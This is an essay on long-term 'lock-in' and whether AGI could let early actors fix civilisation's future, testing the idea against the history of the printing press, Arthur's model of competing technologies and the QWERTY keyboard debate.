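# Can a new technology fix a civilisation's later course? The printing press and the case for lasting lock-in

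## What would it mean for a technology to fix a civilisation's later course?

In writing on the long-term future, lock-in is the idea that some event could settle a civilisation's trajectory, the long-run course of its values, institutions and distribution of power. People who come later either could not depart from what earlier people set up, or could but never would. Those who take the idea seriously usually have a technology in mind, and their leading candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

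Nobody can directly test whether a technology will fix a civilisation's later course, so both sides argue from past technologies. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the prominent disputes over whether AGI will transform society are philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the machines. If they are right, the answer depends a good deal on which historical example one picks and how one interprets it.

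The printing press, in use in Europe since the mid-fifteenth century, is a good test case. It clearly mattered, and we can examine more than five centuries of its consequences. It also affected people's values, where many lock-in theorists expect the lasting effects to be. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, mentions the press for that reason, noting that it changed how people communicated and so played a significant part in the spread of Protestantism. A sceptic can therefore argue that if a machine with effects that large left the people of 1500 with little say over today's world, it is not obvious why a later machine should give its makers more say over the future.

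Whether it did leave them so little say is a historical question. But the challenge is easy to misunderstand even before looking at the history, because people tend to confuse several different properties of a technology.

### Size, speed and control

A technology is transformative if it changes society about as much as farming or industry did. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed roughly that standard for AI in 2016. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) divided this standard into levels. Their example of a narrow transformation is nuclear weapons, which mostly changed war and international relations. They think electricity changed nearly all of life but did not by itself shift measures of human well-being as industry did. They place farming and industry at the highest level, where they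 find no single invention that clearly accounts for the change.

They also call change transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. This packs too much into one term, because it makes every transformative technology permanent by definition. It also leaves open whether anybody steered the permanent result.

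How suddenly a technology advances is separate from how much it changes society. A discontinuity is a jump well ahead of the earlier trend, which AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures by how many years early the progress arrived. It calls a jump of ten to a hundred years at the old rate moderate, and one of a hundred or more large. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the 2007 leap in chess programs at a bit over five years of earlier progress, and life outside computer chess carried on as before. The Industrial Revolution changed society far more, but it took about a century in Britain, and the long-run graphs of output that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot show a sharp bend in the curve rather than a jump.

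An outcome is contingent if different choices or chance events could have changed it. Many contingent outcomes are trivial. For example, the charging plug on an old mobile phone could easily have had a different shape, but the choice mattered very little once the next plug replaced it.

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from a typewriter patent of 1878 and has outlived the typewriter. Economists dispute whether the layout is worse than its rivals, but it doesn't have to be worse to be path dependent. Path dependence also does not require contingency. Computers have a typewriter's keyboard because typewriters came first, and that order was hardly open to choice, though the arrangement of the letters was.

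Leverage is the ability of people at a given time to cause a lasting difference whose value they can foresee. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) describes it as finding something that could go one way or the other and will probably stick, in a foreseeably good or bad way, far into the future. He uses the idea to deny that an important technology automatically offers leverage. Leverage so defined requires contingency, persistence and some foresight, but not size or speed. A written constitution is an example, if methods of social organisation count as technologies, as they do for Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. If the drafters of the American constitution could tell roughly what good it would do, they had leverage without a jump in any technical trend or an upheaval on the scale of farming.

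### Three histories behind a lasting change

Suppose that five hundred years after some invention, a civilisation has a feature that nobody can remove. Quite different histories could have produced it.

The feature may have been going to arise whatever anyone chose. Farming led larger groups of people to live close together, which favoured hierarchy, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this probably moved people's values away from equality too. If every farming society was bound to change in this way, an early farmer with firm egalitarian views might have delayed the change in one valley but made no difference in the long run.

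A technology might also bring about a change that was avoidable and that nobody chose, but that can no longer be reversed. The engineers and customers of the 1880s helped to make civilisation dependent on electricity, though they were not aiming for that and no assembly ever voted for it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that trying to do without electricity today would very likely kill people on a huge scale by disrupting health care and international trade.

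The remaining possibility is that someone made a choice, could have chosen otherwise, and the effects lasted. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a speculative example in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in modified but recognisable form. If the United States wins a race to build AI far beyond human ability, and if the institutions that follow rest on those same values, the founders will have steered the very long-term future in a direction they would have liked. Both conditions are highly uncertain, but the example illustrates the kind of lasting influence in question.

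Of the three histories, only the one in which an early choice sticks gives early people lasting control. Evidence of the other two is often mistaken for evidence of this one. For example, there is no going back from the internet, but that doesn't mean anyone in 1990 had much say in how it developed.

### Lewis on the master generation

In *The Abolition of Man*, three lectures given in 1943, C. S. Lewis described how a choice might become permanent. The lectures criticised subjectivism in education, the view that value judgements only report feelings, but the relevant argument, in the last lecture, does not depend on that criticism.

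Lewis asks his audience to picture the human race from its first generation to its last. Each generation has power over its successors, and limits the power of its predecessors by altering the surroundings it inherited and rebelling against tradition. If one age gained the power, through eugenics and scientific education, to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone who lived afterwards would be subject to that power. Better machines would not free them, because the age that handed down the machines would also have settled how its descendants used them. Nor could later generations catch up by waiting, because the closer a generation lives to the end of the species, the fewer people remain for it to influence. Lewis thinks it almost certain that so powerful an age would also have thrown off tradition, and so escaped its ancestors' power. That age would be "the real master of the human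 species", and within it a small minority would hold the power, perhaps a few hundred people over billions upon billions.

Lewis's argument is conditional. He does not show that eugenics and schooling could ever shape descendants so exactly, and the experience of raising children gives reason to doubt it. But he sees that if they could, no one would have to force later people to stay on course, because their makers would have formed them to want it. Those people might be able to leave in every ordinary sense of "able", which makes lock-in difficult to define.

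### What counts as lock-in

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia in which civilisation survives. He describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". This description fits a population that hates its condition and cannot escape it. Taken by itself, it also fits outcomes that were always inevitable, so it does not distinguish them from outcomes that somebody fixed.

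The bigger problem is deciding for whom leaving must be impossible. A world dictator might be able to abolish the regime tomorrow but never choose to. MacAskill regards cases like this as among the central ones that "lock-in" should cover, and a definition that requires leaving to be impossible excludes them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object on similar grounds. To apply Ord's phrase, one must first say which beings count and what options they have, which is hard when somebody has created those beings to dislike certain changes.

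One could instead define lock-in by persistence. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky describes it as key things about society, such as who holds power or which ideologies dominate, staying in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. The dictator who never changes course counts under this definition. But the definition needs a standard for what counts as staying in place. MacAskill gives the example of a society stuck in a cycle of boom and bust, whose condition keeps changing although its range of possible futures is narrow. A strict standard would exclude this society, and a loose one would include states that nobody would call locked in.

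Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by uncertainty rather than by ability or sameness. An important feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes keeping a non-trivial probability. Global value lock-in is the special case in which all powerful actors end up with values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as random. Without some such device, a historian merely learning more about where things were heading would count as lock-in.

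This definition covers the dictator, since it depends on what people will do and not on what they could do. It also covers human extinction, and a case in which many groups set off to settle space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. It rightly excludes an outcome that was certain all along. The three of them acknowledge a gap in the definition, which treats a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess about society in the same way as the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to changing its mind.

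MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows but finds "lock-in" an awkward word for it, because the word suggests a state with no exit and the definition doesn't require a fixed state. Suppose the United States or China becomes the dominant power after developing superintelligence that does what its makers intend. The winner's system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, but which country won could still affect how well things go. He also sees no bright line, because the definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall is "significant". He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", for effects that meet three conditions: they could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently, they last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of the civilisation's life, and they predictably change the expected value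 of its future.

### Putting numbers on it

Suppose four political orders each have a 25% chance of prevailing in the long run. Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the outcomes, where p is each outcome's probability. Each order contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so the total is 2 bits, the same uncertainty as in two tosses of a fair coin.

Now suppose an event changes the chances to 97, 1, 1 and 1%. The most likely outcome contributes 0.97 × 0.044, or about 0.043 bits, and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.066 bits. The total is about 0.24 bits, so 88% of the uncertainty has gone, and most people would call this lock-in. If the event had changed the chances only to 40, 20, 20 and 20%, about 1.92 bits would remain, which would hardly count as lock-in. The measure has no natural threshold between these two cases.

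The 0.24 figure is also the same whichever order comes out ahead, and whether a founding assembly chose that order or a plague brought it about. So even a steep fall in uncertainty is not evidence that anyone had control. Meeting MacAskill's conditions is not evidence of control either, because an effect that could easily have failed to occur may be due entirely to luck. Control also requires a person who could have chosen otherwise and had some idea of what the choice would lead to.

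His third condition does add value as a consideration, and an event can reduce uncertainty about which order prevails without changing the uncertainty about how good the future will be. Suppose three of the four orders are equally good, scoring 1, and the fourth is a tyranny scoring 0. An event that moves the three good ones from 25% each to 73%, 1% and 1%, while leaving the tyranny at 25%, cuts the uncertainty about which order prevails by half, to just under one bit. The variance in how good the future will be stays at 0.1875, because the event only changes which of the equally good orders is likely. MacAskill accordingly states his own forecast in terms of value. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. This is a personal judgement, and he says he is not confident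 that the events behind it will happen.

### Five views of the long run

How much any of this matters depends on what one thinks the future is like. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman lay out five possible views:

- A: humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years.
- B: Darwinian pressure will spread intelligent life through the stars and push it towards maximal reproductive fitness.
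- C: moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- D: the choices of intelligent life are deeply uncertain, and at no point will anyone be able to predict the next thousand years of them.
- E: it is possible to stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, and in many different shapes, so the long run depends on what happens early on.

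An early choice can last only if the future is open now but can later become fixed. Only E meets both conditions. On A, B and C the future is more or less determined already, and on D it stays open.

The three of them argue for E, with AGI as the means, but they claim only that it would be feasible. They think D is unlikely, and they grant that one could reasonably expect the world to end up as A, B or C describes even if stability is possible. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution that they could not later alter, or perhaps most people, given long enough to think, would come to fairly similar ideas of what is good, so early differences would matter less.

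Karnofsky describes a similar set of futures. In one, governments lock in whatever they like. In another, military competition selects for the most ambitious and aggressive beings, much as in B. In the third, the world stays truly dynamic, though perhaps only because somebody took deliberate steps to keep it so. This complicates the contrast between D and E, because an open future might itself result from an early choice that lasted. He thinks that if which of the three comes about is determined this century, the century would be exceptionally important, even if the outcome is openness.

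Past upheaval only partly helps us choose among these views. If D is right, we would expect the centuries of unplanned change that followed the printing press. That change is also compatible with B, if competition steered it. Defenders of E expect it too, because they think the technology for lasting stability has not arrived yet. The history of the press can therefore be strong evidence against inferring control from a technology's importance. It is evidence against E only to the extent that whatever kept the world changing after 1450 would continue to do so after AGI.

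## What does the printing press show about the power of early choices?

Garfinkel made the sceptical argument in 2018 in reply to an intuitive case for working on AI. The case has three premises: effects on future generations matter most, technology will probably make the world very different over the next thousand years, and AI stands out among the technologies likely to change it. Its conclusion is that working on AI is a good way to gain leverage over the future.

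He largely accepts the premises but denies that the conclusion follows. His counterexamples are electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel. He finds it very hard to imagine what anyone could have done early in their development that would have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. He also thinks it is unclear whether an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry as a whole to go well could have done much that would still make a foreseeable difference today.

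The example is persuasive partly because an early success would often have made no difference later. Suppose the Englishman had won a law in 1780 limiting the hours of child apprentices in the mills. The children of the 1790s would have gained a great deal, but people today would have gained almost nothing, because Parliament first set such limits in 1802 and revised them many times over the following century. Still, the argument depends on our not being able to think of anything better he could have done. Garfinkel offers it as a reason for doubt and says that none of his concerns is meant to be decisive. He remains fairly optimistic about work on AI, because he knows of no other cause that offers much assurance of a long-term effect.

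Garfinkel's talk does not mention the printing press, but a later post on the web forum LessWrong used it, along with electricity and agriculture, to summarise his argument. The post added that we should expect little leverage, because people who develop and adopt technologies tend to follow local economic incentives, which are hard to change without a forceful government or a cultural taboo. This makes the press a better test than the wheel, because governments and churches tried to control it by force and left records of the attempt.

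### How printing spread

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable type in Mainz, between 1446 and 1450. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar (2011) counts 205 European cities with a press by 1500, including 60 of the 100 largest. The British Library's catalogue of books printed before 1501 has 27,873 entries. Rubin (2011), in *Printing and Protestants*, cites the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's estimate of nearly eight million copies, perhaps more than scribes had produced in the previous thousand years. Copying a Bible by hand took one man a year, according to Boston University lecture slides, *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024).

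After allowing for inflation, book prices fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, then fell more slowly. In Dutch figures reported by Dittmar, prices dropped from about a third of their level before Gutenberg to about a sixth over the next three centuries, during which printing technology hardly changed. So the period of very rapid change lasted only about two generations.

Gutenberg had the best chance of controlling printing, and he tried. The hard part was casting durable metal type, which required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony. When one of his business partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to the dead man's house to dismantle a press and remove its parts before the heirs could get them. Rubin writes that Gutenberg and his assistants had a monopoly for only about a decade, until a Bible came off a press in Strasbourg in 1459. Their former apprentices kept the technique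 within the trade for much longer, and nobody is known to have published instructions for casting type until 1540. But these printers ran competing businesses and had no common policy on what to print. According to Dittmar (2013), *New media, firms, ideas, and growth*, more than 7,000 printing firms had existed in over 300 European cities by 1600.

### What the press did to cities

The effects of all this printing are harder to establish. Printers went where they expected customers, so a city with a press might have prospered without one. Dittmar (2011) addresses this problem in two ways.

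He first compares cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not, controlling for population, universities, ports, rivers, political status and the security of property. The cities with a press grew about 20 percentage points more between 1500 and 1600. They had not grown significantly faster in the century before, which counts against the idea that printers simply picked cities that were already doing well.

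His data might still miss some differences between cities, so he also uses their distance from Mainz. Nearly all the early printers had trained with Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices, and they carried the technique outwards, so nearer cities were more likely to get a press early. If distance from Mainz affects growth only through printing, then the extra growth of nearer cities must be due to printing. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument.

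Dittmar estimates that a city twice as far from Mainz as another was about 4 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500 and grew about 2% less over the following century. Going from no chance of a press to certainty is a change 25 times as large, so the difference in growth should also be about 25 times as large, or roughly 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. The unrounded estimates give 0.58, which means 78 percentage points of extra growth.

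Multiplying a small difference by 25 also multiplies any error in it. If distance from Mainz lowered growth by 2% for some reason unconnected with printing, the whole estimated effect would disappear. Dittmar checks for this by looking at the century before printing, and finds no statistically significant link between distance and growth. This check is weaker than it sounds, because his estimate for that century is slightly larger than the later one and falls short of significance only because it is much less precise.

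The advantage seems to have lasted. After allowing for the other characteristics, cities with early presses had grown about 35% more than the rest by 1800. They gained most of this extra growth in the sixteenth century and kept it. Most of the gain went to ports, where merchants could profit from printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping. Dittmar finds only a small and statistically insignificant advantage inland.

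This is a good example of a lasting effect that nobody intended. Dittmar cites historians who describe some early printers as nomads who relied on luck to find a backer, and one of these historians thinks chance influenced where presses spread more than any assessment of profit did. A printer who happened to find a patron in one port rather than another may have changed the relative size of the two cities for three centuries, though he was only trying to earn a living and could not have known it.

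### What the press did to religion

The Reformation is a more important case for the lock-in debate because it concerned people's values. Rubin tests whether cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. He allows for many other differences between cities, including whether a city had a bishop or a university, whether it governed itself, and how far it was from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Martin Luther and Huldrych Zwingli led the early reform movements. He then repeats the test using distance from Mainz as an instrument for having a press.

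| Extra chance of being Protestant, for a city with a press by 1500 | By 1530 | By 1560 | By 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, without the instrument | no significant effect | 9.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Rubin, with the instrument | 52.1 points | 43.6 points | 28.7 points |

The published version of the study, Rubin (2014), reports at least 29 points by 1600.

Rubin attributes the gap between the two rows to the Church, which was among the printers' biggest early customers. Cities where the Church was strong tended to attract presses and also to resist the Reformation, so an ordinary comparison understates how much the press helped Protestantism. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the instrument being valid.

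Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, argues that a correlation between an outcome and distance from a city may not show that city's influence. She simulated a country in which an outcome depended entirely on distance from one randomly chosen place. In 94% of 100,000 trials, distance from a different random place also appeared to matter, at the usual standard of statistical significance. Places near each other tend to be alike, so distance from almost anywhere will correlate with almost anything that varies across a map. She also reran an earlier regression that linked Protestantism with distance from Wittenberg, replacing Wittenberg with each of 25 other places. The results were significant for 24 of them, including Rome and Vienna, the two least likely to have been spreading Protestantism. She adds that presses had reached more than 120 cities by 1480, so distance from Mainz should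 no longer have been much of an obstacle by 1500.

Dittmar can partly defend his result, because he had already tried five other cities in place of Mainz and none produced a significant effect on growth. Even so, the larger figures in both studies look fragile. The smaller ones, about 20 points on city growth and about 10 on religion, depend on fewer assumptions, though they could be wrong in either direction if printers chose their towns for reasons the data don't capture. Even a 10-point effect on which church a city belonged to would be large for a machine.

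The press did not determine the religious map by itself, however large its initial effect was. Rubin's instrumental-variable estimate of that effect almost halves between 1530 and 1600, which he attributes to politics, the further spread of printing and the Catholic counter-offensive. Cologne stayed Catholic although it was one of the leading centres of German printing. Austria had a great many Protestants until Emperor Rudolf II began to suppress their worship in 1578, and their numbers fell sharply after 1620.

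The Peace of Westphalia finally stabilised the religious map in 1648. According to *Adopting a New Religion*, an economic study of the Reformation in German territories, the treaty guaranteed the religious arrangements of 1624 and prevented rulers in the Holy Roman Empire from imposing a change of denomination after that. It is a much better example of people choosing to fix an outcome than anything the printers did, but it bound only the rulers. Zhao cites figures for Augsburg, where Lutherans outnumbered Catholics by seven to three in 1645. By the 1750s the two groups were equal in size, and soon afterwards the Lutherans were a minority.

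### Who tried to steer the press?

Hardly anyone tried to steer printing in its first fifty years. Dittmar, following several historians of the book, describes entry into the trade before 1500 as free and unregulated. The Church ordered indulgences, liturgical books and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. One exception was the archbishop of Mainz, who in the 1480s required scholars to approve translations into German before anyone printed them. Another was the Venetian senate, which in 1469 gave the printer Johann of Speyer the exclusive right to print in the city for five years. He died the next year, the monopoly lapsed, and Venice became the largest printing centre in Europe. Had he lived, printing in Venice might have grown more slowly, but the printers he kept out could have gone to another Italian city.

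Determined efforts to control printing came after Luther. Francis I of France banned all printing in 1535 but soon backed down. The Catholic Church was more persistent. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman *Index of Forbidden Books* in 1559, and the Church kept an Index in force until 1966. It had a real effect in Italy, where presses produced practically no Catholic Bibles in Italian for about two hundred years from the late 1560s. It had very little effect outside the Church's reach, and sometimes helped the books it named. In 1627 Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, published a list of the banned works as a guide to what the library should collect. The astronomer Owen Gingerich, who spent decades examining surviving copies of Copernicus's book on the motion of the planets, found that owners had crossed out the passages the Church objected to in most of the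 copies in Italy and in hardly any elsewhere.

The popes held to the same aim for four centuries but could not control what Europe read, because Europe had many rulers. If a text was illegal in one territory, printers in the next could quickly publish it. Zhao finds that by the end of 1517, two months after Luther's protest, printers had published Luther's writings in five cities as far apart as Wittenberg and Basel. When one of his pamphlets came out in several cities, the versions printed more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg appeared on average only about a month later than the nearer ones.

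Governments had more success when they gave printers a reason to cooperate. In 1557 the English crown granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of the book trade. Its members received a near-monopoly on printing, and in return they searched for and seized unlicensed books. The system broke down in the 1640s and came back in 1662, and Parliament let it lapse for good in 1695. But booksellers had grown used to owning the right to print particular titles, and they lobbied to keep it. This led to the Copyright Act of 1710, which gave the right to authors for a limited term. The crown's choice in 1557 therefore had lasting effects, though the crown intended hardly any of them, and modern copyright descends in part from an arrangement for policing heresy and sedition.

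The Ottoman Empire may be the best evidence that rulers could hold printing back. Muslims there did not print books in Turkish until Ibrahim Müteferrika set up a press in Istanbul, with permission the sultan granted in 1727. Many writers attribute the delay to a ban that Sultan Bayezid II supposedly issued in the 1480s and Selim I renewed in 1515. The historian Kathryn Schwartz, in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), argues that the evidence for a ban is thin and comes largely from European writers who repeated one another. No text of either decree is known to survive, and Jewish refugees from Spain were printing in Hebrew in Istanbul within a few years of arriving. However, the economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argue that sultans had a good motive to obstruct printing, because they relied on religious scholars for legitimacy and cheap books would have weakened those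 scholars. Weak demand and the large number of professional scribes may also have delayed printing.

If the sultans banned printing, a deliberate decision held off a major technology for well over two centuries, which is more influence than the sceptic would expect. If there was no ban, the delay came from the ordinary incentives that the LessWrong post describes, and nobody chose it. The delay was temporary in either case.

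Chinese printers had been using carved wooden blocks for centuries when Gutenberg was born, and the Boston University slides date movable type in China to around the year 1000. Korean monks printed a Buddhist text with metal type in 1377, and from 1403 Korean kings ran type foundries, mostly to supply officials and scholars. Chinese publishers had a large commercial market but mainly used woodblocks until the nineteenth century, because making and sorting type for thousands of characters was expensive. Much the same invention had quite different consequences depending on the script, the market and who owned the equipment, so it is hard to argue that the technology alone determined the European outcome. But the differences came mostly from conditions that nobody had chosen with printing in mind.

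### Would someone else have invented it?

If rivals were about to succeed, Gutenberg's own decisions mattered less. Dittmar mentions attempts to develop printing at about the same time in Avignon and Haarlem. Conditions also favoured printing, since paper mills spread into Germany between 1390 and 1450, and merchants, lawyers and officials in the towns wanted books. Gutenberg may not have completed the invention. Dittmar cites a computer analysis of a papal bull he printed in 1456, which found hundreds of different versions of each letter. This suggests he was casting only a few letters at a time, and that other printers may have helped work out how to mass-produce type.

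Given all this, Europe would probably have had a press before long, but we can't tell exactly when, and the timing could have mattered for the Reformation. If the breakthrough had come thirty years later and presses had then spread at the same pace, Luther in 1517 would have had roughly the network that existed in 1487, with presses in well over 100 cities. That would probably have been enough. If the breakthrough had come sixty years later, printing would have barely left its first workshop when he made his protest, and he might have failed as earlier reformers had.

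Gutenberg may have made a large difference to the sixteenth century even if someone else would have invented the printing press by 1550 without him. But he would not have controlled what that difference was, since he could not have known that Martin Luther, who was not yet born, would want to print eight-page pamphlets.

### Did print fix texts, or did people?

Historians also disagree about how much the technology did on its own. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), Eisenstein argued that print itself changed what scholars could do. When scribes copy a book, each copy adds new mistakes, so texts become less accurate over time and scholars must work hard to recover what earlier people knew. A press produces hundreds of nearly identical copies. Readers in distant cities can compare the same page with their own observations and send in corrections, so the next edition can be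 better than the last. She called this property typographical fixity and thought it was a precondition for modern science.

Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books lacked this property. Printers corrected pages mid-run and bound the old sheets together with the new. Pirates reprinted popular works carelessly. Readers could not assume that a book contained what its author had written, and had to consider who had made it and who was selling it. In Johns's account, print became reliable because people worked to make it so: booksellers guarded their reputations, the Stationers' Company kept a register of titles, and scientific bodies such as the Royal Society vouched for what they published.

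Other evidence supports Johns about trust. Zhao notes that false imprints were common in the Reformation, and that so many pamphlets were falsely labelled as coming from Wittenberg that they distort modern data. The media theorist Jeff Jarvis, in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, says people at first distrusted print because anyone could produce a pamphlet, and relied more on those they knew. But Eisenstein's argument about copying still has force. In 1631 the king's printers in London left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery. A scribe's slip would have spoiled one Bible, while theirs spoiled a whole edition. Because the copies shared the mistake, the authorities knew exactly what to look for and could call them in. Rubin makes a related reply to Johns. He cites Johns for the view that scribal culture survived for more than a century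 after Gutenberg, but thinks that what counted for the spread of the Reformation was how fast a press could reproduce a text.

How much early users of the press could shape its consequences depends on whether Eisenstein or Johns is right. If Eisenstein is right, the main consequences came from the machine itself, and a different set of printers would also have brought them about. If Johns is right, much depended on the institutions that people built around the press, so people had more choices to make. But they made those choices over two centuries and kept revising them, as the history of English licensing shows, so even Johns's view gives no special influence to those who came first.

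### How far the comparison goes

Luther is the best candidate for someone who used the press to make a lasting and deliberate difference. Rubin cites an estimate that he wrote 30 publications between 1517 and 1520, which sold more than 300,000 copies. Luther called printing "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace". Hundreds of millions of people now belong to churches that trace their origin to the movement he began. His influence is consistent with Garfinkel's view, which is that long-lasting lock-in is rare and that choices around major religions are probably its clearest examples. Luther had this influence as a preacher and writer, nearly seventy years after the press was invented. He also set out to reform the Church from within, not to divide it, and could not have predicted the religious wars of the following century.

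The Church paid for the early growth of the printing industry without foreseeing that it would later print attacks on the Church. Jarvis points out that the essay, the modern novel and the newspaper appeared only around 1600, a century and a half after Gutenberg's Bible, so the first printers didn't know what the main uses of the press would be.

On the whole, the press seems to have widened what later people could do. It made dissenting opinions cheaper to publish and earlier work easier to build on, and it made censorship harder wherever a neighbouring ruler tolerated the printer. In 1450 people could reasonably have expected western Europe to have one Church for a long time, but by 1550 many religious futures were possible. If lock-in means that far fewer outcomes remain likely than before, this was close to the opposite. Some possibilities did narrow, as in the Italian book trade or the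 Westphalian settlement, but this came from governments and churches trying to contain the effects of printing.

The comparison therefore refutes one argument for lock-in, which is that if a technology will change the world, the people who develop it will decide how. One counterexample is enough because the argument is meant to apply to important technologies in general. The comparison cannot show that no technology would ever give its makers such power, because the press is only one case, and the people who chose it already had a view about what it would illustrate.

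The press also had features that made it hard to control. Anyone who learned the trade could set up a rival shop for the equivalent of four to ten years of a craftsman's wages. A press could not enforce a rule or detect when somebody broke one. Printers and censors died, and their successors had their own ideas. A technology with these features would probably be about as hard to control, but the history of printing is a much weaker guide to a technology without them.

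## How long do early choices last in ordinary history?

European ports that got a press early stayed ahead of their neighbours for about three centuries, though no printer planned this. Economists have a general explanation for how a small early event can have such a lasting effect when a choice becomes more attractive as more people make it.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The best-known version of this account is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks one technology and keeps it. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. But each adoption makes that technology more valuable to the next buyer, for example because engineers learn from its use.

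Suppose that buyers choosing between A and B value their favourite at 4.5 points more than the other when both have equally many users, and that each extra user adds one point. While A leads by four or fewer, people who like B still choose B. Once A leads by five, they choose A too, as does everyone after them, so A's lead can only grow. The same happens for B if it gets five ahead.

Until one side gets that far, each buyer is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. If the lead is now d, it will next be d + 1 or d − 1, and the average of (d + 1)² and (d − 1)² is d² + 1. So the square of the lead grows by one per adoption, on average. The contest ends when the lead reaches five and its square reaches 25, so it takes 25 adoptions on average. Each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning, and its quality doesn't affect the result.

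The lead a technology needs to lock in depends on how strong people's preferences are compared with the gain from each adoption. *Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, adapts an example from Arthur in which a technology has to get more than 20 adoptions ahead. This takes an average of 21², or 441, adoptions.

Someone who wanted A to win could greatly improve its chances early on. With a threshold of five, A's chance of winning when it leads by d is (5 + d)/10. Persuading the first buyer to take A therefore raises its chance from 50% to 60%, and persuading the first three raises it to 80%. But if B wins and a hundred more people then adopt it, bringing back even one buyer who naturally prefers A would take a subsidy of more than 100 points.

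All of this depends on increasing returns. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, Arthur (1983) also considers technologies that become less attractive with use, such as hydroelectric power once engineers have dammed the best sites. Buyers then turn to whichever technology is behind, the market splits about evenly, and early accidents stop mattering. Two technologies can also share a market if the gains from experience run out before either is far enough ahead to dominate it.

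Even with increasing returns, the outcome is permanent partly because the model assumes that no third technology ever arrives and that buyers never act together. Arthur's example is an island where drivers gradually settle on one side of the road, after which small inducements to individual drivers would achieve nothing. But a government can order everybody to switch at once, as Sweden did when it moved its traffic from the left to the right one Sunday morning in September 1967. Arthur also listed the American colour television system among the early choices that are hard to escape, but American broadcasters largely abandoned it in 2009.

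### Was QWERTY a mistake?

Economists took up the QWERTY keyboard after the economic historian Paul David told its story in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington, the arms manufacturer, began producing the machine in 1873 with nearly today's layout. The United States probably had not many more than 5,000 of these machines at the start of the 1880s, and over the next fifteen years engineers found other ways to prevent jams.

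By then, however, people were learning to touch-type, and the method had used the QWERTY layout from the start. Offices bought machines that typists could already use, so new typists learned the same layout. Rival manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so the manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David dates the lock-in to the mid-1890s.

In "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY", Paul David concluded that the typewriter industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments that had supposedly found that retraining typists on the keyboard layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s would pay for itself within ten days.

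*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that Dvorak's layout is better than QWERTY. Their 1996 article in *Reason*, *Typing Errors*, discusses the Navy report on the two layouts. The report measured the Dvorak group's progress from the first test to the last, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which made that group's progress look smaller. According to a later investigator, Dvorak himself ran the experiment, and he owned the patent on the layout.

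That investigator, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day, and needed well over 25 days to regain their QWERTY speed. They then improved more slowly than ten typists of matching skill who trained further on QWERTY. According to Puffert, other studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at two to six per cent at most. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

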